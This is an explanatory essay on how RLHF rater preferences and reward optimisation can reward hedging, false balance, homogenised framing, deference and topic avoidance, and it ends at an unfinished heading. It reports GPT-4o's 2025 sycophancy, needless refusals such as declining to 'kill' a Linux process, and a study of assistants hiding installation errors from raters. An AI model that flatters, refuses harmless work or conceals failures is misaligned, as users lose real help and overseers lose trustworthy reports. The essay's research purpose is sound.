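# Biases that raters reward response by response but that harm users in aggregate

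## How AI answers are rated, and the five habits in question

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are large language models, programs that write by predicting text a word or part of a word at a time. Their first training, on enormous amounts of text, teaches them only to continue whatever text they receive. Developers then train them further to answer questions, partly by using ratings of answer quality. A rater either scores a single answer or picks the better of two answers to the same question. The rater may be a person or a second model used in place of a person.

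A rater sees one answer or one pair of answers at a time, while the public receives millions. Five habits might therefore seem acceptable in each answer yet cause harm in aggregate: presenting lopsided evidence as evenly balanced, adding caveats by reflex, giving everyone the same angle, adopting the majority view without examining it, and avoiding sensitive subjects. Whether raters reward these habits and whether the habits cause harm are separate empirical questions, and the evidence on them varies considerably by habit.

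### From a choice to a score

The best-known way of using such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect raters' preferences between answers and train another model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

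In an early interface at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, the rater held a conversation with the model, saw two candidate replies, and marked a preference on an eight-point scale. The scale ran from strongly preferring one reply to strongly preferring the other, with no midpoint for a tie. Before training the reward model, the developers kept only which reply the rater preferred, so a faint preference counted as much as a strong one. Lambert points out that the chosen answer may be incorrect, since the rater only has to prefer it to the alternative, and sometimes both are wrong.

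To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and makes the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.8, the gap is 0.4 and the formula gives A a 60% chance of winning. Scores of 101.2 and 100.8 would give the same 60%, because only the gap matters. During training, the penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is about 0.51 if the rater picks A and 0.91 if the rater picks B. Training shifts the scores to reduce the average penalty.

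Suppose that a hundred raters compare two versions of an answer that differ only in a closing caveat, and sixty of them pick the version with the caveat. The average penalty is smallest when the formula yields 60%, which gives the version with the caveat a score about 0.4 higher. This bonus is the same whether the sixty raters had a good reason or shared a quirk. Because the reward model is a language model that outputs a single number, it may also apply the bonus to questions that no rater saw.

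In the last step the language model writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The model's policy is its rule for answering: the probability that it gives to each possible answer to a prompt. Developers also subtract a penalty for drift away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before RLHF:

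training reward = r(answer) − λ × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and λ sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

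The penalty slows the drift, but r remains a prediction of approval, and approval is only a stand-in for an answer's value to the person who asked. When training pushes too hard on such a stand-in, the score keeps rising while real quality peaks and then declines. Lambert calls this over-optimization. The common signs he lists in early chat models include hedging, sycophancy, over-apologising and refusing harmless requests. He does not settle which errors in the process produce them. The same optimisation can also turn a slight bias among raters into a marked habit of the model.

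### Models as raters

Many raters are now models, largely because they cost less than people. By Lambert's figures for 2026, one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and a preference from a capable model costs less than a cent. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced, a model receives a written principle and two answers and picks the answer that fits the principle better. In one widely copied set of instructions, model judges are told to assess helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail impartially, and not to favour an answer for its length or its position on the page. These criteria apply to each answer on its own, and none of them covers how closely it resembles the answers other users received.

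Nobody outside the companies knows the mix of human and model judgements behind the latest assistants. The mix matters because humans and models make different kinds of errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but not very biased, while model preferences are consistent but more biased. Noise averages out over a million comparisons, but a consistent bias remains. Researchers have already found one such bias in model judges, which tend to favour their own answers over those of other models.

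### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Raters may approve of answers that are not good for users. This possibility became a practical concern in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and made it markedly sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes AI sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, especially through flattery and agreement. According to Lambert, one user told the model that they felt like both a god and a prophet, and the model praised this as "incredibly powerful".

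OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of how the update came to be released. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, of the model's memory of past conversations and of fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

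Before release, the model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared sets of questions without involving users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new model and the company compared their ratings and patterns of use with those of other users. These results generally looked good too, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers, who talk with each candidate model as their job, reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they spoke of tone and style and did not name sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the good test results despite the testers' concerns, and later described this as the wrong decision.

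The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It acted partly because the model flattered users, but it reported that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It linked this behaviour to risks to mental health and to emotional over-reliance. In a shorter statement from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little thought to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It added that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, all starting from a single default personality.

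This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake. The company published no figures from the A/B test and described no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the part played by the thumbs signal is an informed guess (the company itself speaks of an "early assessment"). The case is also an imperfect model for the habits considered here, because users noticed within days and the screenshots they shared looked bad individually. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the results laughable and sometimes worrisome. A habit could last much longer if each response looked fine by itself.

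### Five habits

False balance means presenting two positions as about equally well supported when the evidence clearly favours one. A user who asks whether homeopathic tablets cure hay fever might get this reply: "Many people report relief from homeopathic remedies, and practitioners cite studies in their favour. Other experts put the benefit down to the placebo effect. You may want to weigh both views." Each sentence is defensible and the tone offends nobody, but a reader could conclude that the trials are evenly split.

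OpenAI asks its models not to steer users with an agenda and to be objective by default in its Model Spec, which sets out how they should behave. A reply that gives each camp a sentence appears to follow these rules, so a rater could cite them in its favour. It may also be the safest reply to show to raters of unknown politics, since people's sense of what is balanced depends on their own views. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) cites a 2018 British survey in which 41% of left-wing respondents thought the BBC leaned right and 9% thought it leaned left, while 50% of right-wing respondents thought it leaned left and 14% thought it leaned right. The survey was about a broadcaster, so it is only a plausible guess that raters of AI answers differ in a similar way.

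Two-sided answers are often right. The LessWrong page of *On OpenAI's Model Spec* includes a complaint about "vaguely both sidesist" answers and a useful suggestion to separate claims of fact from judgements of value. Whether a city should spend money on a stadium is partly a question of values, so a fair answer gives the competing ones. If the answer also covers whether earlier stadiums paid for themselves, which is a question of fact, it should favour one side as strongly as the evidence does.

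Reflexive hedging means adding qualifications that do not reflect how uncertain a claim is. An example is "The capital of Australia is generally considered to be Canberra, though it is always worth checking an up-to-date source." The answer is correct and the caution adds only half a line, so a rater in a hurry may well let it pass or even count it as care. But a user who sees the same caution attached to a settled fact and a doubtful diagnosis cannot use it to tell which one is uncertain.

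Homogenised framing means that many people receive the same angle, structure or examples when several would have been equally good. For instance, a best man asks for help with a wedding speech, and the assistant suggests opening with how he met the groom, moving on to something the groom taught him, and closing with a toast to the couple. The advice is sound, and a rater would be right to approve it. The problem is visible only when the answer is compared with the advice given to ten thousand other best men.

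A model shows deference to consensus when it adopts the majority or official view without weighing the evidence for it. For example, a user might supply two new trials and ask whether they undermine a medical guideline, and the model might reply, "Current guidelines still recommend this treatment, and the bodies behind them review the evidence carefully, so I would follow their advice." This answer doesn't address the trials. It sounds responsible and may well be right, because official bodies are usually better informed than a lone reader with two papers, but when the guideline is wrong, every user who asks will get the same wrong answer.

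Topic avoidance means declining, deflecting or giving an empty answer to a legitimate question because its subject is sensitive. Asked which of two parties' housing plans would lead to more new homes, an assistant might reply: "Housing is a subject on which people hold strong views. I would encourage you to read both manifestos and consult a range of trusted sources." A rater checking for political bias would find none, but the answer doesn't help the user compare the plans. In cruder cases, a single word triggers the refusal. Lambert reproduces an exchange in which a model, asked how to kill (stop) a Linux process, declined on the ground that harming living beings is wrong. He adds that such refusals have become less common. Written policy has also moved against them. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that a later version of the Model Spec includes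 a rule that no topic is off limits, apart from a set of safety rules.

### Four things that people call hedging

People who complain about hedging often treat four kinds of sentence as one. Invented replies to one question, whether trees would make a street cooler in summer, show how they differ.

| Kind | Invented reply | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Words of uncertainty | "Trees will probably cool your street by a degree or two." | When the strength of the word matches the strength of the evidence |
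| Vague claims | "Trees can affect local conditions in a number of ways." | Rarely, since the sentence says too little to be wrong |
| Standard disclaimers | "I am only an AI, so please consult a qualified arborist." | When the stakes are high and a professional could add something |
| "There are many views" | "People disagree about whether street trees are a good idea." | When the dispute is real and bears on the question |

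Counting words like "probably" and "may" will flag the first reply, the most informative of the four, and miss the second, the least informative. Training that penalized every such word would make models sound more certain than is justified. Disclaimers need separate treatment because they can accompany a definite answer. The phrase "there are many views" is false balance if the evidence strongly favors one side, topic avoidance if nothing follows it, and an accurate report if people really do disagree about values, so it is not always hedging. Lambert's list of signs of over-optimization has a single entry for hedging, so it cannot show which kind RLHF encourages.

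### What a charge against a habit must establish

The claim that raters reward a habit in individual responses, and that this harms users in aggregate, has four connected steps. Each step needs a different kind of evidence.

1. Raters prefer the habit. They choose answers that have it over answers of equal quality that lack it.
2. Training strengthens it. The model shows more of it after RLHF than the reference model did.
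3. Deployed models show it, in reply to the sorts of question that people actually ask.
4. The accumulated result harms people. Here the evidence has to come from users or from public discussion, since a count of phrases in model answers cannot supply it.

Even in the GPT-4o episode, the evidence for the four points is not equally strong. The deployed model was indisputably sycophantic. The evidence that raters preferred this is the A/B test and OpenAI's remark about user feedback, both reported without numbers. The company blames its mix of reward signals for the change in the model, which is plausible but has not been tested publicly. On harm, the company mentions distress and risks in its two statements but measures neither.

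A habit may also reach a deployed model for reasons other than raters' preferences. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the defaults in the first version of the Model Spec included expressing uncertainty and not trying to change anyone's mind. A developer who trains a model on such rules will get some hedging and some even-handedness regardless of what raters like. Lambert similarly traces the early refusals partly to the instructions companies gave their deployed models and to their guidelines for choosing training data. An audit that finds a habit in a deployed model therefore establishes the third link but not the first two.

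## Why scores for single answers miss harm that accumulates

A harm lowers a model's average rating only if it lowers the rating of some particular answer. Harm that comes from many answers combined, or that appears weeks after the rating, can occur without lowering any rating.

### Equal ratings, different distributions

Suppose 1,000 residents of a town ask an assistant what to consider before a public meeting about a proposed stadium. The assistant can focus on the cost to taxpayers or on traffic on match days. Raters give each answer 4.3 out of 5. Under one policy, the assistant gives all 1,000 residents the cost answer. Under a mixed policy, it gives 500 the cost answer and 500 the traffic answer.

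The average rating is a sum over answers, with each answer weighted by how often the policy gives it:

average rating = Σ p(answer) × r(answer)

For the single-answer policy this is 1 × 4.3 = 4.3, and for the mixed policy it is 0.5 × 4.3 + 0.5 × 4.3 = 4.3. Shannon entropy, a common measure of diversity, tells the two policies apart:

entropy = −Σ p(answer) × log₂ p(answer)

Under the mixed policy, which has an entropy of 1 bit, two residents picked at random have read the same answer about half the time. Under the single-answer policy, which has an entropy of 0 bits, they always have, so if most people at the meeting raise what they read, traffic may never come up. A rater could not have marked the cost answer down for this, because the same text does no such harm when only half the town receives it.

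The average rating is linear in the probabilities, so an answer adds the same amount per recipient whatever everyone else receives, whereas its contribution to entropy depends on how common it already is. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) writes the RLHF objective as an expectation over single outputs and observes that "some preferences are inherently distributional", with gender balance as its example. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that ordinary expected-reward objectives always have a deterministic optimal policy, so they cannot guarantee diversity. In the stadium case, the mixed policy ties for first place, but a small change in ratings would break the tie. If raters gave the cost answer 4.31, giving it to everyone would produce the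 best average, 0.005 points above the even split.

The penalty for drift from the reference model does depend on the whole distribution of answers, but it pulls the trained model towards the reference model's mix, whatever that is. If the reference model gave the cost answer nine times in ten, the penalty pulls towards nine in ten, whether or not that would help the town.

A better summary of the same scores doesn't solve the problem. *SHARP* (2026), a framework for measuring social harm, replaces the average with statistics that give more weight to the worst cases, but its three model judges still evaluate each response alone. Each stadium policy produces a thousand scores of 4.3, so the two policies have the same mean, median and worst score.

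Users often need low entropy. If the residents ask when the meeting starts, they should all get the same answer. Casper and colleagues give a subtler example, in which a model that assigns 90% probability to "yes" should answer "probably" every time, rather than "yes" to nine users and "no" to the tenth. Measuring how similar a model's answers are therefore doesn't show harm without a separate argument that variety would have been valuable. In the stadium example, that argument depends on what the meeting would lose if nobody mentioned traffic.

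### Mistakes that everyone shares

Variety also matters when people pool their judgements. The standard result is Condorcet's jury theorem. In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) states it for an odd number of voters who choose between two options, are equally accurate, do better than chance and vote independently. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is correct rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

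Take 101 people who are each right 70% of the time. A correct majority needs at least 51 correct votes, so its probability is

Σ C(101, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to k = 101

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 101. The sum is more than 99.9%, and the majority is wrong only about once in 77,000 questions. Even three such people reach 78%, and eleven reach 92%. Now suppose that all 101 people ask the same assistant, which is also right 70% of the time, and repeat what it tells them. Their majority is right 70% of the time. A rater who checked individual answers would find 70% of them correct in both cases.

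Most people would do something in between. Karge describes a model in which each voter copies an outside opinion leader with a fixed probability and otherwise uses their own judgement. If the assistant plays the leader and is exactly as accurate as the voters, the calculation for 101 people gives these results:

| Chance that a person copies the assistant | Each person is right | The majority is right | Correlation between two people's votes |
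|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | More than 99.9% | 0 |
| 20% | 70% | About 97% | 0.04 |
| 40% | 70% | About 72% | 0.16 |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 1 |

The drop between 20% and 40% occurs because, when the assistant is wrong, correct votes come only from people who did not copy it. If c is the chance of copying, these votes make up about 0.7 × (1 − c) of the total, which exceeds a half only when c is below about 29%. A large enough group then outvotes the assistant's mistakes, but at higher rates of copying it is right only when the assistant is. Karge shows that the correlation between two votes in this model is c², so the threshold corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08, which someone comparing people in pairs could easily dismiss.

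Asking several assistants does not fully restore independence, because different models often make the same mistakes. On a multiple-choice benchmark of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of that shortfall may come from including weaker models in the vote. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which uses votes from 28 models on four tasks, also notes that models often err on the same cases.

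Model raters have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine model judges was worth about as much as two independent ones. Hard questions can lead even independent judges to make the same mistakes, so the study also measured how far the panel fell short of simulated judges who had the same error patterns at each level of difficulty but voted independently. A developer who adds more model raters may therefore get much less correction than they would expect from the number of raters.

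A person reading the answers can't see any of this. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a unanimously wrong panel looks the same as a unanimously right one. By their formula, if five independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time all agree, they are right 98.6% of the time. If all five repeat one source, the figure stays at 70%. Independent advisers also often disagree. If twenty of them are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always correct, but the user sees at least two votes on each side in about 61% of cases.

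The comparison with 101 independent people overlooks the errors that people share, though. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent. An assistant may also be far more accurate than the people who consult it. If it is right 95% of the time and they are right 70% of the time, someone with a question about their own tax return would do better to use its answer. The collective loss arises when a group pools its judgements, as in an election or a scientific field, and its members would otherwise have been reasonably independent.

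### Algorithmic monoculture

Pooling is one case of a wider problem called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. A sudden shock that the algorithm handles badly can harm them all at once, much as one disease can destroy a region planted with a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can also do damage without any shock.

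In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can use its own evaluators, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or a shared algorithm that ranks candidates more accurately. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the available candidate it ranks highest. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires last gets the algorithm's second choice, and a single ranking error can worsen both hires. If that firm used its own evaluators instead, they would assess the remaining candidates independently.

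Kleinberg and Raghavan prove, under two conditions on how the rankings behave, that for human evaluators of any accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that lowers the average quality of the two hires when both firms use it instead of their own evaluators. Each firm still does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. The algorithm would score higher for both firms in a test that evaluated each ranking method for one firm at a time.

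Later work suggests that the loss is often modest. Hedden and Raghavan report that in a more general model, where firms choose freely among ranking methods, the best possible total welfare is at most twice what the firms reach on their own. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. Hedden and Raghavan also simulated hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates. A shared algorithm that averaged many independent estimates performed best, separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did somewhat worse. On this evidence, sharing a tool is harmful mainly when it loses information that separate judges would have had. An assistant that combined many people's independent views might avoid the problem, but Hedden and Raghavan warn that such pooling may not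 be feasible.

Competition can also counteract sameness. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, argues from a game-theoretic model that producers who compete for customers or attention have an incentive to be different, and that an AI model that scores well in isolation may be of little value to them. Job applicants who ask for help with a cover letter have a reason to avoid the standard version, but the residents at the stadium meeting don't, because none of them gains personally from raising the point that the others missed.

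Monoculture can also concentrate failures on the same people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenisation and measure it as a ratio:

homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

If three assistants each wrongly refuse to help 10% of users, and the refusals are independent, 0.1% of users (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get no help from any of them. If all three refuse the same users, that share is 10%, or 100 times the share expected under independence. Each assistant's refusal rate is 10% in both cases, so scoring them separately cannot reveal the difference. In experiments on prediction tasks, Bommasani and colleagues found that shared training data reliably raised the ratio of the actual share to the share expected under independence. Building on the same pretrained model had mixed effects,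 depending on how developers adapted it to each task.

Hedden and Raghavan reject this complaint as it applies to jobs, because with a fixed number of vacancies, the same number of candidates go without work however the firms rank them. That reply doesn't apply to the three assistants, because helping one user doesn't leave less help for another. Hedden and Raghavan also accept that a shared ranking would probably exclude more people where nothing limits the number of winners. Their example is film awards, where every jury could honour the same actor.

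### One user over time

Harm can also accumulate across the answers one person receives. Someone who asks an assistant twenty questions a week and gets a warning to consult a professional with every answer will have received about eighty warnings after a month. Perhaps three of them mattered, but the user has probably stopped reading them by then. A rater who sees one of those three hasn't read the others, so they approve of it and have no way to know that the user will skip it.

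*Position* (2026), which advocates training language models to serve users' well-being, argues that one-shot preference tests are good at detecting immediate quality but bad at detecting delayed consequences such as regret, entrenched beliefs and gradual over-reliance. It refers to families who described weeks of mounting reliance on chatbots, lost sleep and growing grandiosity, sometimes ending in emergency intervention, and who rarely traced the harm to a single catastrophic reply. These accounts show that serious harm can develop without one obviously terrible answer. But they have no comparison group and concern emotional dependence and delusion, so they are not evidence that repeated caveats or evasions cause comparable harm.

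Cost makes this problem worse. Casper and colleagues expect RLHF to work less well in long conversations because rating them is expensive, and developers with a fixed budget must choose between doing so and collecting feedback efficiently.

Delay can also hide the effects of a single answer. A patient who follows an assistant's advice may find out only months later whether the treatment worked, but the rater scores the answer within minutes. In this case the outcome can still be traced to one answer, so a developer could wait and ask the user again, as in tests with delayed feedback.

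### What the rater does not know

Sometimes the problem is already in the answer, but the rater lacks the information to see it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses RLHF in cases where the rater observes only part of what happened. In one example, an assistant installs software, and the rater sees only a log of messages. The assistant can keep error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention a program, the assistant may have hidden a failed installation or may never have tried to install it. A rater who is not suspicious enough prefers this log to one that shows an error, so training teaches the assistant to hide errors.

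In the formal version, the rater forms a belief about what happened from the part they can see, then judges the expected value under that belief. Lang and colleagues prove that, if each course of events always looks the same to the rater, RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy that looks best. If that policy is not actually the best, it must show at least one of two faults compared with the best policy. It may cause the rater to overestimate its results (deceptive inflation), or it may give up real value to keep the rater from underestimating them (overjustification). They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

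A person rating a chat answer can read all of it but may not know the evidence behind it. For example, a rater who does not know the homeopathy trials must guess whether an even-handed answer reflects evenly divided evidence. Casper and colleagues add that limited time, attention or care can have the same effect as missing information. A needless caveat may work like the student's long report, since it reassures the rater but is slightly worse for the reader. This extrapolates from the theory, as Lang and colleagues ran their experiments on toy installation tasks with a simulated rater.

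Asking raters to choose between two answers can make the problem worse. Casper and colleagues imagine one kind of output that raters always value at 1, and another that they value at 10 in 40% of cases but overlook and value at 0 in the other 60%. The second kind averages 4 but loses to the first in 60% of comparisons. If the first kind is a vague two-sided answer and the second is a direct answer whose merit only well-informed raters recognise, the reward model would score the vague answer higher, although it is worth less on average.

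Developers could try to correct for what raters miss. Lang and colleagues tested a training method that was given the simulated rater's beliefs, and it produced the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF failed. But they also prove that two different accounts of what the rater values can sometimes lead to the same choices in every comparison, so no amount of data would show which account is true.

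### The answer nobody compared

Raters compare only the answers on the screen, so their ratings contain no sign of a better answer that is missing. This gap can become permanent when developers collect new ratings on the output of a model they have already trained. Casper and colleagues explain that features with underestimated rewards gradually vanish from the data, and that errors become hard to correct once the model stops producing diverse alternatives. For example, if the assistant always gives the cost answer about the stadium, nobody rates the traffic answer.

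Hedden and Raghavan study a simple version of this problem. In their simulation, 1,000 people take turns choosing between two options with unknown success rates, and each person picks the option with the better record so far. When everyone shares one record, a run of bad luck can make people abandon the better option, and they then gather no new evidence about it that could correct the record. When people are split into groups with separate records, some groups are likely to stay with the better option, and an observer who later pools the records can identify it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a shared record is more likely than separate records to leave the better option unrecognised. They consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture.

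They also explain why it may be less serious in practice. Large platforms deliberately show some users options with lower estimated quality to learn about those options, and even small differences in users' tastes can generate enough experimentation. An assistant's developer could similarly sample unusual answers for raters to judge. That would show whether the traffic answer is good, but the average rating would still not depend on whether anyone receives it.

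### Would better-informed raters be enough?

Better rating would catch some of these faults, but not all of them. A fault is hidden in practice if a rater with expert knowledge, access to sources and plenty of time could find it in a single answer, but actual raters tend not to. It is hidden in principle if even a perfectly informed rater could not find it without seeing other answers. Most of the five habits are partly hidden in practice and partly hidden in principle.

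| Habit | What an ideal rater could find in one answer | What stays hidden without other answers |
|---|---|---|
| False balance | The evidence on a settled fact is lopsided, but the answer makes it look even | Whether the assistant treats comparable disputes alike |
| Reflexive hedging | The caveat does not fit the uncertainty of the claim | Repeated caveats have taught the user to ignore them |
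| Homogenised framing | Nothing, if the framing is sound | Everyone else received the same framing |
| Deference to consensus | The answer ignores the evidence that the user supplied | Many people will share the mistake if the consensus is wrong |
| Topic avoidance | A legitimate question has no real answer | The assistant avoids one side's questions more often, or every assistant avoids the same subject |

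The objection holds for false balance on a settled fact and for unnecessary refusals. An expert who knows the homeopathy trials can mark down an answer that presents them as evenly split. Assessors can also look for missing help in individual answers if their instructions ask for it, as *IatroBench* (2026) shows. This benchmark of clinical questions scored the harm from what models said separately from the harm from what they left out. Average harm from omission ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 across six models, while harm from what the models said stayed below 0.5 for four of them. The judge was Claude Opus, and Opus also had the lowest omission score, so the ranking deserves some caution.

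The objection mostly succeeds for reflexive hedging. A rater who knows how certain a claim is can penalise an unwarranted caveat. If that removed most needless caveats, users would also have less reason to ignore the ones that remain.

However, expertise and time can only help so much. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which people evaluating a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Better raters would catch more of the faults that are hidden in practice, but they shouldn't be expected to match the ideal rater in the table.

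The harm from deference to consensus is split more evenly between what a rater can see in a single answer and what appears only across many. The ideal rater can see that an answer about a medical guideline never discusses the two trials the user supplied. But suppose the answer weighs the trials carefully, sides with the guideline on good grounds, and is wrong because the whole field is wrong. It deserves a high score given the knowledge available at the time. The harm arises because all the other users received the same reasonable mistake, so few people are left to notice it.

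The objection fails for homogenised framing. The cost answer about the stadium contains no error for an expert to discover, and its rating of 4.3 may be exactly right. Lang and colleagues discuss an idealised rater who knows the assistant's exact policy and reasons perfectly, so that apparent value equals real value. But real value in their model is an average over separate runs, so removing every error about individual runs would still leave a harm that depends on how the runs combine.

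One could also tell the rater how often other users receive each answer. The rater could then reward rare answers, but the score would no longer describe the answer alone. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the reward that corresponds to maximising entropy as minus the logarithm of how often the policy produces the outcome, apart from a constant. If 90% of residents receive the cost answer, it earns a bonus of 0.15 bits and the traffic answer earns 3.32. Once the split is even, each earns 1 bit, although neither text has changed. Ratings would therefore be out of date as soon as training changed the mix. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead scores several outputs together, multiplying a measure of the set's success by a measure of its diversity.

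## How training enlarges a slight preference

If 55 out of 100 raters prefer an answer with a caveat to the same answer without one, ordinary RLHF can push a model toward adding the caveat much more than 55% of the time. How much more depends on the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

### The policy that RLHF aims for

Training maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty, whose size is usually written β rather than λ. For any one question, the policy that does this best is

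policy(answer) = ref(answer) × exp(r(answer) / β) / Z

where ref(answer) is the answer's probability under the reference model, and Z is the sum of ref(answer) × exp(r(answer) / β) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Solving this equation for r and substituting the result into the quantity that training maximises shows why. For any candidate policy p, that quantity becomes β × log Z minus β times the KL divergence between p and the policy above. Z doesn't depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best p is the policy above. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give the proof in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* and credit the formula to earlier work by Rafailov and colleagues.

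Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and raters split 55:45 between them. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that split into a reward gap of log(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. At β = 0.1 the favoured answer's weight is exp(0.20 / 0.1), or about 7.4 times the other's, which gives it 88% of the probability. Halving β to 0.05 squares the ratio and raises the share to 98%. The same calculation for other splits gives these results:

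| Raters' split | Favoured answer at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51:49 | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 55:45 | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60:40 | 60% | 98% | More than 99.9% |
| 70:30 | 70% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

Training enlarges differences in quality in the same way. If the caveat adds 0.20 to the reward but the direct answer is better by 0.30 in other respects, the direct answer leads by 0.10, and at β = 0.1 the version with the caveat falls to 27%. A slight bias therefore matters most when the answers are otherwise nearly tied, such as two equally good openings for a wedding speech or two answers that differ only by a harmless caveat.

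These figures describe the target of training, but a real model may stop well short of it, and a real reward model's estimate of the gap may be wrong. Xiao and colleagues note that reward models tend to overfit their training comparisons, and that when they do, β partly recalibrates the reward and may cause fairly little distortion.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the trained model practically ignores the minority's preference. A small β can cause it, as the table shows, but their main argument concerns the reference model. Even at β = 1, the trained model reproduces the raters' split only if the reference model gave both answers equally often. If raters split 55:45 but the reference model gave the favoured answer 90% of the time, the trained model gives it about 92% of the time. If the reference model gave it only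 10% of the time, the trained model gives it about 12% of the time, although most raters prefer it. Neither a perfect reward model nor a larger set of comparisons would change these figures. Xiao and colleagues also prove that replacing the KL penalty with other measures of the same family does not remove the bias.

Researchers tested how lopsided real reference models are by drawing pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and comparing the probabilities within each pair. One answer often had nearly all of the pair's probability, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words) and shrinks rapidly as the answer grows. These probabilities are for exact wordings, and two long answers that express the same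 opinion can differ enormously in probability, so a lopsided pair doesn't necessarily mean that a minority opinion has disappeared.

As a correction, they propose preference matching, which drops the reference model from the penalty and instead rewards the policy for spreading its probability:

training reward = r(answer) − log policy(answer)

The average of the second term is the policy's entropy, and the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r). If raters split 55:45 between two answers, the model then gives those answers in the same ratio. Xiao and colleagues want this only for questions with no single correct answer, since nobody benefits if a model names the wrong capital of Australia as often as raters do.

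The plain version failed in practice. Most possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and the reward model had not learned to give them low enough scores. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, a measure of how improbable text is under a language model, was 2,344, compared with about 7 with ordinary RLHF. One sample from Llama-2-7B repeated the word "thank". The repaired version applies the entropy term only to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model and keeps the usual penalty for the rest. It reduced the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

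But the repaired version usually had lower entropy than ordinary RLHF, so matching raters' preferences more closely didn't make answers more varied. Preference matching also keeps the raters' biases, so if 55% of them like a needless caveat, 55% of users will still get one.

### A preference for familiar text

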